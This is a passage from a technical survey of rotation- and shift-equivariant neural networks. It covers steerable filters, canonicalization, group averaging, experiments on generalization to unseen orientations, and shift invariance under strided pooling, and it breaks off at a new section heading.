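A 3-by-3 filter that takes a grayscale image and outputs an arrow at each pixel has 18 numbers, two for each offset. Rotating the image moves its grayscale values without changing them, so the condition becomes K(gv) = ρ_out(g) K(v). If K(1, 0) = (a, b), a quarter turn forces K(0, 1) = (−b, a), and two more turns fix the remaining edge offsets. The four corners likewise share one free pair. The center does not move, so its arrow must stay the same when rotated, which means it must be (0, 0). That leaves 4 free numbers. With a = 1 and the other three at zero, the filter takes differences between opposite neighbors, which is the usual estimate of an image's gradient.

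Group convolution fits the same framework. *E(2)-Equivariant Graph Planning for Navigation* (2023) shows that group convolution over quarter turns is equivalent to a steerable convolution whose features are lists of four numbers that a rotation reorders.

ReLU on each component works for those permuted lists but not for arrows, as the (1, 1) example showed, because a rotation mixes an arrow's components instead of swapping their places. Steerable networks use a gate instead. The network computes a number s that doesn't change under rotation, applies any activation σ to it, and multiplies the arrow v by σ(s). Rotation by a matrix R is linear, so σ(s)(Rv) = R(σ(s)v). For example, suppose s is the arrow's length and the gate shortens every arrow by 2. The arrow (3, 4) has length 5, so the gate is 3/5 and the output is (1.8, 2.4). After a quarter turn the arrow is (−4, 3), its length and gate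 haven't changed, and the output is (−2.4, 1.8), which is the first output after a quarter turn.

A layer may add arrows together with learned weights, but it must use the same weight for all components of an arrow, and it can't add a constant arrow. Wang points out that these sums include every equivariant linear map between arrows in three dimensions, but not in the plane. Plane rotations commute, so turning every arrow by 90 degrees is also equivariant, yet no weighted sum of the input arrows does this. A planar network limited to such sums therefore could not turn a single input arrow into one at right angles to it.

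Exact equivariance holds for every rotation of atoms in space, but only for quarter turns on a pixel grid. The extra computation comes from features finer than arrows. A feature of degree l has 2l + 1 components, so a number, with one component, has degree 0, and an arrow, with three, has degree 1. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that combining all features up to degree L takes on the order of L⁶ operations, or L³ with a later method. Doubling L therefore multiplies the work by 64, or by 8 with the later method.

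### Distances and angles as inputs

An ordinary network can be made exactly symmetric without special layers by giving it only quantities that do not change under rotation. According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, this was the first approach to exact rotational invariance, and it used distances, angles and dihedral angles (the twist about a bond) as inputs. The output is exactly invariant under every rotation and shift, whatever the network computes from these inputs. The order of the atoms still matters unless the network also sums over them.

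The output has to be invariant too, but forces can still be computed as the negative gradient of a predicted energy. If E(Rx) = E(x) for every rotation R, differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at Rx is R times the gradient at x, so the forces rotate with the molecule.

The main drawback is lost information. Ten atoms have 45 pairwise distances and a hundred have 4,950, so models of large systems keep only those between neighbors. If a model of water keeps only the two oxygen–hydrogen distances, it can't distinguish the bent molecule from a straightened one. Even the full list of distances is the same for a molecule and its mirror image, so a model that uses only distances can't predict properties that depend on handedness. Adding a signed dihedral angle distinguishes the two. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that atoms in such a network can't pass directions to each other, since their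 messages contain only numbers.

### Averaging over the group

Group averaging makes any model f invariant by running it on every transformed copy of the input:

f_avg(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g⁻¹x), with the sum over all g in G,

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. Replacing x by hx only changes the order of the terms. For an equivariant output, each term becomes g f(g⁻¹x), so that the wrapper turns the prediction back before averaging.

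The average is exactly invariant, but it requires |G| runs of the model, which is 4 for quarter turns and 3.6 million for the orderings of ten atoms. It can still be inaccurate. If we wrapped the plain digit network from the opening case after training, three of the four predictions averaged for an upright digit would come from orientations the network had never trained on. Training with the average in place avoids this.

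A smaller sample of transformations gives approximate symmetry. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) measures a function's asymmetry by the mean of |f(x) − f(gx)|² over inputs and transformations. It proves that, for a finite group G, a fixed list of about log|G|/ε transformations, with a leading constant of at most 8/3, is enough to reduce the asymmetry of every function in a class to at most ε times its original value. In the paper's illustration, five random rotations from a group of 100 make a lopsided function look nearly round.

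For the orderings of ten atoms, reducing the squared error tenfold takes at most about 400 samples instead of 3.6 million. But because the error is squared, the typical difference between f(x) and f(gx) falls only to about 32% of its original size. Reducing that difference to 1% takes up to 400,000 samples, and for 0.3% the bound on the number of samples exceeds the 3.6 million orderings. The error is also averaged over inputs in every pose, so it can be larger for an individual input.

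The logarithm comes from requiring one list of transformations to work for all functions at once. For a single network, using n random transformations divides the asymmetry by n on average, however large the group is.

Exact symmetry requires averaging over all |G| transformations once the class of functions is rich enough. If a function is 1 at one pose of an object and 0 at all its other poses, an average that omits even one transformation will be 0 at some pose and positive at others. Simpler classes need fewer transformations. For a linear function of a point in the plane, averaging over the identity and a half turn gives zero everywhere, which is invariant under all four quarter turns. Tahmasebi and Weber show that for reorderings of ten numbers, polynomials of degree up to 54 are already rich enough to need the full average.

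Their lower bound applies to lists that are the same for every input. A small list can be exact if it may depend on the input. Such a list F(x), known as a frame, must satisfy F(hx) = h F(x), so that the average contains the same terms for hx as for x. For a cloud of atoms, one can line up its longest, middle and shortest axes with the coordinate axes. Each axis can still point either way, which leaves four rotations to average over. If two axes have equal length, the alignment isn't unique.

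### Canonicalization

A frame with a single member is a canonicalization. The wrapper moves each input x to one standard member of its orbit, y(x), and runs the ordinary network f once on y(x). If y(gx) = y(x) for every g, then f(y(x)) is exactly invariant for any f. For an equivariant output, the wrapper undoes the move by applying its inverse to the prediction. Besides the single run, the only computation needed is finding y(x).

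Some standard forms are easy to choose. Subtracting the average position removes shifts, and sorting removes the order of a list of numbers. Both are continuous, so a tiny change in the input causes only a tiny change in the standard form. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no continuous choice exists for many other symmetries, including reordering two or more points in the plane or in space, and rotating a set of points about a fixed center when there are at least as many points as dimensions.

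A canonicalization for reorderings of points in the plane can't be continuous, and two points are enough to show this. Suppose the points are the ends of a stick, and the canonicalization lists one end first. As the stick turns through 180 degrees, a continuous choice can't jump from one end to the other, so the same end stays first. After the half turn, the points occupy the original two positions, but the one listed first is now at the other position. The same set of points then has two different standard orders, which the definition of a canonicalization forbids. Sorting works for numbers because two points on a line can't trade places without meeting.

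For rotations, a natural rule turns the cloud until its first point lies on the positive x-axis. If the first point is at (0.001, 0), the cloud stays where it is. Moving that point by 0.002, to (−0.001, 0), makes the rule turn the whole cloud by 180 degrees. By the theorem, every other rule has such a jump somewhere.

The wrapped model is still exactly invariant, but it can put two nearly identical inputs into different standard poses and make quite different predictions for them. This jump in the prediction is small if the inner network has already learned to treat those poses alike. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that standard poses chosen for each atom's neighborhood are typically robust to random disturbances, especially after training on noisy data. Jumps are a bigger problem for simulations that compute forces from the slope of the energy, since the slope doesn't exist at a jump.

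Dym and colleagues show that, for reorderings of points in two or more dimensions, an ordinary frame must average over all n! orderings to always preserve continuity, and that for rotations of the plane no finite frame always preserves it. They instead use a weighted average, in which the weight of each candidate pose falls to zero as that pose becomes ambiguous. In the plane, each of the n candidate poses aligns one point with the x-axis, and poses based on points near the center get no weight. The average takes up to n runs of the model, or up to n(n − 1) in three dimensions, which is 90 for ten atoms.

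They tested the permutation version on MNIST digits converted to clouds of 100 points in random order, with a plain network as the classifier.

| Treatment of the order of the points | Accuracy with one ordering per test digit | Accuracy with 25 orderings averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | – |
| Sorted from left to right | 85.6% | – |
| Weighted frame, fixed set of sorting directions | 75.5% | 88.4% |
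| Weighted frame, all sorting directions | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| Random sample of all orderings | 21.0% | 22.6% |

Sorting from left to right accounts for most of the gain, even though it is discontinuous. The weighted frames add about three points with 25 runs per digit but lose about ten with a single run. Their invariance was only approximate because the experiment sampled from the frames. In the last row, averaging 25 orderings makes the output less dependent on order, but the underlying network had never learned to read digits from shuffled points.

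Canonicalization can also give the inner network inputs in an unfamiliar pose. Urbano, Romero and colleagues (2025) point out in *RECON* that methods which learn a standard pose from unlabelled data often settle on an arbitrary one, such as a 7 lying on its side. A classifier trained on upright digits would then be exactly invariant but inaccurate at every orientation. They estimate the typical pose of similar objects in the data and rotate the standard pose to match it, so they can put the wrapper in front of a frozen, pretrained model. When a trained network finds the pose, the symmetry is only as exact as that network's equivariance.

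### Why training cannot undo the symmetry

Training changes the weights of an exactly equivariant network, so an optimizer that ignores symmetry might gradually make the network less symmetric. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, a paper on training language models, observe that Adam, the most widely used family of training algorithms, rescales each weight's update separately and so ignores the symmetries of weight matrices. Wang shows that such an optimizer can't break an equivariant network's symmetry if the symmetry is part of how the network stores its weights.

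A layer that maps one three-dimensional vector to another has a matrix W with nine entries. Equivariance requires W to commute with every rotation, which leaves only multiples of the identity, W = mI. If the program stores only the number m and builds W from it, the layer stays equivariant whatever value the optimizer gives m. Group convolution stores one filter and generates the rotated copies, so it is also equivariant for any values of its weights, as are gates. Wang trained a full three-dimensional model with three optimizers, and each time its equivariance error stayed at the level of rounding error.

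If the program instead stores all nine entries and starts them at mI, training can move the matrix out of the symmetric family. Wang tested this with a slightly larger matrix and noisy data. The freely stored matrix ended 0.015 away from the family under Adam and 0.005 away under plain gradient descent, while the constrained version's distance stayed exactly zero under both. Adam may drift further because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which magnifies small, noisy gradients.

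A wrapper that averages over the whole group or canonicalizes the input by a fixed rule also makes the model symmetric, whatever the weights of the inner network.

A penalty, by contrast, leaves the network unconstrained and adds λ times its squared equivariance error to the training loss. Suppose w measures how far the network departs from symmetry, and w = 1 fits the noisy training data best. Minimizing (w − 1)² + λw² gives w = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 for λ = 9 and 0.01 for λ = 99 but never zero. In one of Wang's experiments, a penalty removed 54% of an unconstrained predictor's excess error at unseen orientations. Even if the penalty reached zero, the network would be guaranteed to be symmetric only on the inputs and transformations used to compute it.

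## Experiments that train on some transformations and test on all

An experiment on unseen transformations trains a model on some of the transformations in a group and tests it on all of them. Experimenters usually build the test set by transforming each held-out example by known amounts. Every orientation then contains the same objects, so any difference in error between orientations comes from the model. If the task lacks the symmetry, the transformed examples have wrong labels, and the experimenters need fresh data. They usually summarize the results as the ratio of the highest error on any unseen transformation to the error on the seen ones.

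### Training on a 90-degree wedge

Wang ran a long series of such experiments with world models on a laptop and reported them in a single-author preprint. All the training scenes had orientations within one 90-degree range. Wang compared equivariant networks that stored their features as arrows with plain networks that had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters and were trained the same way, without augmentation. One of the worlds was PushT, a simulated table on which a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and the other consisted of clouds of points in three dimensions that move under a synthetic, rotation-symmetric rule.

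| Experiment | Equivariant model, every orientation | Plain model, seen orientations | Plain model, worst unseen case | Plain model's ratio (median of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, rotation in the plane | 0.26 | 1.14 | 15.70 | 12.7 |
| Point clouds, rotation in space | 0.23 | 0.31 | 5.28 | 17.2 |
| Point clouds, rotation and shifts | 0.23 | 0.12 | 18.85 | 24.8 |

An error of 1 means the model does no better than predicting no change. The errors come from single runs, so their ratio may differ from the median ratio in the last column. The equivariant model's ratio was 1.00 in every run, which only confirms that the implementation is correct. The plain network's failure is the informative result, because nothing guaranteed it in advance.

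The three rows are not equally good evidence. In the PushT experiment, the plain network scored 1.14 even on the orientations it had trained on, so its ratio compares a useless prediction with a much worse one. The rotated point clouds are a fairer test because the plain network predicted reasonably well inside the wedge. In the last row, much of the plain network's increase in error comes from the shifts. At test time it received raw coordinates far larger than any in training, whereas the equivariant network first subtracts the cloud's average position, a step that could also be added to a plain network.

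The ratio also grows when a model gets better at the seen orientations. In the last row, the plain network's error inside the wedge was about half the equivariant network's, which inflates its ratio. Wang warns that absolute errors from different models are not directly comparable either, because each model's error is computed in its own latent space.

The equivariant model's errors of 0.23 and 0.26 are moderate. The 0.43 mentioned earlier comes from a separate experiment with 512 training examples and a fixed number of weight updates. These errors may be lower than they would be on real dynamics, because Wang built the synthetic rules from the same kinds of operation as the equivariant network, which could therefore represent them well.

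A further PushT experiment shows where the plain network fails. There the networks predicted the positions and directions of the objects themselves.

| Predicted quantity | Equivariant model, every orientation | Plain model, seen | Plain model, worst unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the pusher | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.089 |
| Position of the block | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Direction the block faces | 0.56 | 0.77 | 2.33 |

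The plain network still predicts the pusher well at unseen orientations because the pusher moves almost exactly as commanded. That rule is nearly linear, and the values of a linear function on a quarter of all directions determine it everywhere. The way a block turns when pushed off-center is not linear, so examples from one quarter of directions don't determine how it turns in the others.

### Real trajectories, several objects and more data

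Wang repeated the test on 40 recorded episodes from DROID, a collection of real robot-arm movements. The arm usually points down, with a median deviation of 11 degrees, so the recordings cover a narrow range of orientations. Each network had to predict the arm's next pose from its current pose and the commanded movement. On held-out recordings, the equivariant network's error was 0.003 and the plain network's was 0.004. When the recordings were randomly rotated in space, the plain network's error rose 11.4-fold, though only to about 0.05, while the equivariant network's stayed the same. A program computed the rotated movements from the recorded ones, so no robot performed them.

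Tests on scenes with two objects separate the effects of different symmetries. A model that subtracts each object's average position and then processes each object with the same network is invariant to the objects' positions and equivariant to their order. Wang compared two such models, only one of which was also rotation-equivariant. Moving the objects to new places did not change either model's error. Rotating the objects to unseen orientations did not change the rotation-equivariant model's error but multiplied the other model's error by a median of 16.7, so invariance to position did not protect against rotation.

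More training data from the wedge did not reliably improve the plain network's performance outside it. In the learning-curve experiment, each model received 600 weight updates regardless of training set size.

| Training examples | Equivariant model, all orientations | Plain model, inside the wedge | Plain model, random orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
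| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

Inside the wedge, the plain network is more accurate than the equivariant network at every size, so it is the better choice when the test data come from the same wedge. The gap outside the wedge depends partly on the length of training. When Wang instead let the number of updates grow with the data, the plain network's error at random orientations fell from 2.25 with 512 examples to 0.64 with 2,048, then rose to 0.96 with 8,192, about four times the equivariant network's error. Past a certain point, fitting the seen orientations more closely made the plain network's predictions elsewhere worse.

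At unseen orientations, control can degrade much less than one-step prediction. Wang used the 3D models to steer point clouds toward a target orientation, with a planner that has the same symmetry. Over 200 tasks, the plain model's final error was only 1.064 times as large at unseen orientations as at seen ones, although its one-step prediction error was around 17 times as large. Replanning after every step presumably corrects many of the mistakes. In a harder version of the task, where the goal was given only as a latent vector, the equivariant model ended 16.1 degrees from the goal at every orientation. The plain model ended 15.2 degrees away at the seen orientation and between 14.0 and 48.7 degrees away at four unseen ones.

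### Rotated copies in the training set

The plain networks in these comparisons had no rotated training data, which makes them a weak baseline if the experimenter already knows the symmetry. Wang tested augmentation in a simpler setting, with networks that predict the state directly instead of a latent vector. Without augmentation, the plain network's ratio was 67 in two dimensions and 951 in three. Training on rotated copies covering the whole group reduced it to 1.06 and 1.46. The ratios of 12.7 and 17.2 come from the latent models, so comparing them with 1.06 and 1.46 would misstate how much augmentation helped.

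Full augmentation gave nearly as low a prediction error as building the symmetry in, at least in two dimensions. But the augmented networks' equivariance error settled at about 8% of the output's size in two dimensions and 5% in three, compared with roughly 10⁻⁷ for the equivariant network.

Augmentation over part of the group worked much less well. Wang supplied rotated copies over half the circle, or over all 3D rotations of at most 90 degrees, and tested on the remaining rotations. The plain network still had much higher error on those rotations when it was up to 16 times as wide and trained on up to 16 times as many scenes. In two dimensions, the ratio rose from 29.8 for the smallest network with the least data to 48.9 for the largest network with the most, because the error fell faster on the covered half than on the other half. In three dimensions, the ratio stayed between 41 and 106.

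The latent world model was a harder test of augmentation. Augmentation over all 3D rotations reduced the plain model's ratio in closed-loop control from 1.401 to 1.071, with a confidence interval of 1.008 to 1.119, while the equivariant model's ratio was 1.000. The augmented model's equivariance error did not shrink, but that error assumes that the latent vector turns in the same way as the equivariant model's. The plain model is not trained to do this, so the control result is a better guide to what augmentation achieved.

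Wang also averaged a plain network over a fixed set of rotations, during both training and testing. The ratio was 466 with four rotations, 96 with 12, and 1.16 with the 60 rotations of the icosahedron, which took 85 times as long to run. Aligning each cloud with its principal axes gave a ratio of 1.00 with a single run of the network, but this method's equivariance error grew for clouds whose axes have nearly equal lengths.

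### Fluid flow and ocean currents

Wang and colleagues had earlier applied the same design to symmetries other than rotation. They simulated Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the turbulent motion of a layer of fluid heated from below, and trained networks to forecast the velocity field up to ten steps ahead. They then made four transformed versions of the test set by adding a random constant velocity to the flow, multiplying all velocities by a random number between 0 and 2, rotating the flow by random quarter turns, or rescaling its speed, size and duration together.

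Each equivariant network had one of the four symmetries and was tested on the matching shift. The experiments used two standard architectures, ResNet and U-net, and also included plain versions trained on three times as much data, including randomly transformed copies. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in the paper's units.

| Shift of the test set | Architecture | Plain | Plain with augmentation | Equivariant |
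|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity added | ResNet | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Velocities multiplied | ResNet | 4.30 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Speed, size and duration rescaled | ResNet | 1.96 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| Quarter turns | U-net | 2.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

All the networks had similar errors on the original test set, about 0.7 for the equivariant ones. The plain networks therefore lost most of their accuracy under every shift, and augmentation recovered much but not all of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the augmented networks lacked the capacity to learn both the symmetry and the fluid's behavior.

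Forecast errors stayed steadier for some equivariant networks than for others. The networks built for added velocity and for multiplied velocities had zero measured equivariance error, and their forecast errors barely changed (from 0.71 to 0.71, and from 0.69 to 0.67). The rescaling network was only approximately equivariant, and its forecast error rose from 0.70 to 0.85. For quarter turns, the equivariant U-net had an equivariance error of 0.79, against 1.55 for the plain U-net, so the equivariant architecture removed only about half of the equivariance error.

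The energy spectrum of a flow describes how much of its energy is in eddies of each size. A quarter turn doesn't change the size of any eddy, so an exactly equivariant network would have the same spectrum error on turned and unturned data. The rotationally symmetric U-net's spectrum error was 0.11 on the original test set and 1.16 on the turned one, while its forecast error rose only from 0.68 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues claim equivariance only up to discretization error. The U-net repeatedly shrinks and enlarges its feature maps, which is a likely source of the discrepancy.

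For ocean currents, they trained on patches of the Atlantic, Indian and North Pacific Oceans and tested on later dates and on a patch of the South Pacific. They report that every equivariant network had a lower forecast error than its plain counterpart, and that the rotation-equivariant ones had much lower spectrum errors. Augmentation sometimes reduced the forecast error slightly but made the spectrum error worse. The theorem's equality of errors does not explain these gains, because a new stretch of ocean is not a rotated or rescaled copy of an old one. The result is evidence that the symmetries improved the networks' forecasts in general.

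### Turning upright shapes in every direction

Papers on spherical convolutions and on Vector Neurons helped establish a standard version of this design for 3D shape recognition. The training shapes are rotated only about the vertical axis, while the test shapes are rotated in any direction, so a chair may be on its side or upside down. A classifier invariant only under rotations about the vertical axis may classify a tipped chair differently from an upright one. One that is invariant under all rotations must score the same whether the test shapes are rotated about the vertical axis or in any direction. The comparison also includes a run with all rotations in both training and testing, which shows whether a plain network can learn the task when trained on shapes in every orientation.

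In Wang's robot data, rotations about the vertical axis alone multiplied the plain network's error by 7.4, and rotations in all directions multiplied it by 11.4. The difference is modest because the arm's training poses covered neither set of rotations well.

Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, feed an ordinary sequence network several rotated views of the same object and let the network combine them, which encourages equivariance without enforcing it. On the 3D objects of ModelNet40, they supplied views turned about the x-axis and the y-axis, left z-axis rotations out of training, and tested on objects turned about the z-axis. Replacing half turns with quarter turns raised accuracy on the held-out axis by 8.97 percentage points and changed accuracy on unrotated objects by only 0.33 points. Adding views turned about the z-axis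 gained only 0.51 points more.

The structure of the rotation group suggests a reason. Half turns about x and y combine only into a half turn about z. But a quarter turn about x, then one about y, then the reverse of the first, gives a quarter turn about z. Views that use quarter turns about two axes therefore include the rotations needed to produce quarter turns about the third. For an exactly equivariant model, this explanation would be conclusive, as the earlier result on composing symmetries showed. For this method it is only plausible, and Li and Cheng do not claim that tests at a finite set of angles certify equivariance at all angles.

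### When only some classes appear in every pose

In all these experiments, the training set lacks the same transformations for every object. A child, by contrast, may see toys from every side but wardrobes only upright, and still recognize a wardrobe that has fallen over. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) asked whether ordinary networks can likewise extend a symmetry from classes seen under all of its transformations to a class seen under only some of them.

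In one experiment, three architectures were trained on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 45 degrees: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. The training set left out the upright images of one digit, such as 5, but included the other nine digits at all eight angles. All three networks did about as well on ordinary held-out images as on training images, but considerably worse on the upright images of the incomplete digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more and finer angles did, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

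Their explanation uses kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. A function called a kernel measures these similarities, and the weights are chosen to reproduce the training labels. In the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer, training a network amounts to kernel regression with a kernel determined by the architecture, so Perin and Deny could study the network through its kernel.

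Their basic case has two classes with labels +1 and −1. Each class is a single orbit of N poses, and the training set contains all but one of the 2N points. If the points of the two classes alternate around a ring, the similarity of two points depends only on how many steps apart they are. The matrix K of all similarities then has simple waves around the ring as its eigenvectors. The labels, which alternate between +1 and −1, form the fastest wave, and its eigenvalue is called λ_N. The error at the missing point is

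error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues).

The formula follows from a standard identity for kernel regression, in which the error at a left-out point i has size |(K⁻¹y)ᵢ| / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of labels. Because y is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ_N, K⁻¹y is y/λ_N, and its entries have size 1/λ_N. All the points on the ring are equivalent, so the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ all equal the average of the inverse eigenvalues. The classification is correct whenever the error is below 1, because the prediction then has the right sign.

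The smallest example has two poses per class. Suppose each point has similarity 1 to itself, s to the other pose of its own class, and d to either pose of the other class. The eigenvalues are 1 + s + 2d, 1 − s (twice), and 1 + s − 2d, where the last is λ_N. If s = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the error is 0.70, so the prediction for a missing point labeled +1 is +0.30, which has the correct sign. If s = 0.1 and d = 0.4, the error is 2.19 and the prediction is −1.19, which has the wrong sign. Seeing the other class in both poses does not help in either case, because those examples enter the calculation only as points with a different label, at some distance from the missing one.

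According to the theory, the network generalizes to a missing pose when the classes are far enough apart, as measured by the kernel, and the poses within each class are close enough together. In effect, the network fills in the missing pose from its neighbors on the same orbit. This works when a digit at 0 degrees looks much like the same digit at 10 degrees, and fails when the nearest example is 45 degrees away. The theory predicts that performance improves gradually as the angles between poses get smaller, without a sudden jump, which matches what Perin and Deny saw in trained networks.

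The same formula recovers the exact guarantee for a network that is invariant by construction. The network's kernel treats all poses of an object as identical, so s = 1. The eigenvalue 1 − s is then zero, its inverse is infinite, and the error at the missing pose is zero. Perin and Deny prove this for shifted images and a convolutional network that ends by averaging over all positions. A convolutional network that ends in a fully connected layer lacks this guarantee, because that layer can treat the same feature differently in different places. On shifted digits, the averaging network made no error at the missing position, and the other network did not generalize well.

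Averaging over positions also helped with rotation, although it does not guarantee generalization to unseen rotations. The network that did this had remarkably low but nonzero error at the missing angle, and the theory's approximations were less accurate for it. Perin and Deny speculate that rotated copies of a digit share enough small local patterns for such a network to match them.

The theory relies on several approximations. Pairs of real digit orbits do not alternate around a ring, so the similarity matrix has to be averaged into the required form. With 13 examples per class, the formula still predicted which datasets would be harder, but no longer the size of the error. A real network's kernel also changes during training, while an infinitely wide network's does not. The conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry from examples is therefore well supported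 for small networks on rotated digits, but less so for networks whose features change a lot during training.

### Testing beyond the augmented range

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, found a different result for point clouds. They trained small Transformers to classify 3D shapes from ModelNet10, which has ten categories, using the coordinates of each shape's points. Each experiment used one type of transformation: rotations, reflections, shifts or changes of size. The training set contained only small transformations, and a separate test set contained only larger ones. They report that the Transformers became approximately invariant well beyond the range of their training data. All the models they compared handled changes of size well, while shifts were the hardest. DeepSets, which adds up a code for each point, did little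 better than guessing under large shifts.

The Transformer's attention mechanism may explain this. For each pair of points, it computes a score xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where x is a point's feature vector and B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two vectors, which rotation does not change. A network that learns weights close to this simple setting while training on small rotations will therefore also handle large ones. In the trained models, the attention scores stayed nearly constant as the shapes turned. For shifts, the models appeared to use one point as a landmark and subtract its position from the others.

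Such a network need not find the exact solution. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that the attention pattern stays the same as long as certain differences between scores do, and that a matrix other than a multiple of the identity can preserve those differences for the particular shapes and rotations in the training set. When the models had to predict vectors that rotate with the shape, another learned matrix was not a multiple of the identity. The researchers did not intervene on the mechanisms they identified, so they leave open whether these cause the invariance.

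This result is compatible with the failure on rotated digits because the data come in different forms. Rotating a point cloud multiplies every coordinate vector by the same matrix, which cancels in inner products. Rotating an image moves brightness values between pixels, and a network that reads the pixels has no comparably simple operation to cancel the move. However, using coordinates is not enough to ensure generalization, since Wang's augmented plain networks also worked on 3D coordinates and failed badly at angles beyond 90 degrees.

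## Strides, pooling and padding on a pixel grid

A square pixel grid can represent whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns exactly. Ordinary convolution is equivariant to the shifts, and group convolution is equivariant to both, yet many networks built from these layers change their answers when the image moves by one pixel or turns by 90 degrees. The usual causes are the steps that shrink a feature map (the grid of values a layer outputs) and the way filters handle the edge of the image.

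Networks shrink their feature maps to save memory and arithmetic, and to let each value in a later layer depend on a larger part of the image. The stride of a layer is the distance its filter or pooling window moves between applications. A layer with stride 2 gives the same result as one that computes a value at every position and then discards every second value along each axis. The first step is equivariant to shifts, but discarding values at fixed positions, known as subsampling, is not.

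### One-pixel shifts

Consider a signal with eight positions arranged in a ring, so that a value leaving at the right end comes back in at the left:

0 0 1 4 2 0 0 0

Max pooling with a window and stride of 2 takes the larger value of each pair, so the signal 0 0 1 4 2 0 0 0 becomes 0 4 2 0. If the signal moves one place to the right, it becomes 0 0 0 1 4 2 0 0, and the output is 0 1 4 0. No shift turns one output into the other. Their averages also differ (1.5 and 1.25), so a classifier that averages the output over positions can change its answer. If the signal moves two places, the output is 0 0 4 2, which is the original output moved by one place.

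*Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) shows that a convolution with stride s is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. Strides multiply from layer to layer. ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, typically halve the feature map five times for full-size photographs, so they are guaranteed to be equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts.

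Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, measured how often a network assigns an image and a randomly shifted copy to the same class, which they call consistency. A ResNet-18 gave both the same class for 80.39% of ImageNet photographs with shifts of up to 32 pixels.

Blurring the feature map before subsampling only partly helps. Suppose a layer averages neighboring pairs on a ring of four values, 0 2 4 −2, which gives 1 3 1 −1. Keeping every second value yields either (1, 1) or (3, −1), depending on the starting position. Both pairs sum to 2, so a final average would not change with a one-pixel shift. But if the next layer applies ReLU, the sums become 2 and 3. Chaman and Dokmanić show that even ideal blurring leaves this problem.

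### Choosing the sampling positions from the signal

Their own remedy, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which values to keep based on the values themselves. In the ring of eight, max pooling at every position gives 0 1 4 4 2 0 0 0. Keeping every second value gives either 0 4 2 0 or 1 4 0 0. The layer keeps the one with the larger sum of squares, which is the first (20 against 17). After the one-place shift, the pooled signal is 0 0 1 4 4 2 0 0, and the two options are 0 1 4 0 and 0 4 2 0. The layer now keeps the second, so its output is still 0 4 2 0.

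This works because a shift only swaps the candidates and moves them along the ring, and neither changes a candidate's sum of squares. An image has four candidates at stride 2, one for each choice of starting row and column. ReLU and later convolutions receive the same values up to a shift, and a final average over positions removes the shift.

The results below are for ResNet-18 models that Chaman and Dokmanić trained without shifted images. The convolutions and the test shifts both wrapped around the image edges, as in the ring.

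| Subsampling | Consistency, CIFAR-10 | Consistency, ImageNet | Accuracy on unshifted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.88% | 80.39% | 64.88% |
| Blur with a 5-by-5 filter | 98.19% | 87.88% | 66.85% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 67.05% |

The adaptive network was also perfectly consistent before training, as expected of an exact symmetry. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, though. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images, the network stayed 100% consistent while its accuracy fell from 93.97% to 44.79%. A network that had learned shift invariance from augmented data was less consistent on images unlike those it had trained on, at 84.94% for upside-down images compared with 97.84% for ordinary test images.

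The method fails if two candidates have exactly the same sum of squares. When Chaman and Dokmanić combined adaptive sampling with blurring, this happened for 2 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with one blur filter and for 10 with another. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) instead trains the selection rule along with the rest of the network.

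Adaptive sampling alone is enough for classification, but it loses information that an equivariant output needs. In the example, the output was 0 4 2 0 both before and after the one-place shift, so it doesn't show that the signal moved. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) makes this point.

In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) keep the missing information by outputting the offset along with the values. In the example, the offset is 0 before the shift and 1 after it. A second one-place shift returns the offset to 0 and moves the values along by one place, like a carry in binary addition. When the network later enlarges the feature map, it uses the offset to put each value back where it came from.

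Their rule takes the offset from the position of the largest value. This requires that value to be unique, but after the max pooling above, 4 occurs twice. They suggest adding more equivariant layers before the comparison to break such ties.

Xu and colleagues extended the construction to rotations and tested it on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The training images showed shapes in the top-left quarter of the picture, at angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The test images showed hearts at every position and angle. An autoencoder equivariant to shifts and quarter turns generalized well to all of them. Training on a 90-degree range is enough for this model because quarter turns map that range onto the rest of the circle. A version equivariant only to shifts generalized to new positions but not to new angles.

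An autoencoder with group convolutions and ordinary subsampling did not generalize to new poses, even though its convolutions were equivariant to quarter turns. But the model also had fully connected layers, which are not equivariant either, so the subsampling was not the only difference.

### When quarter turns survive a stride

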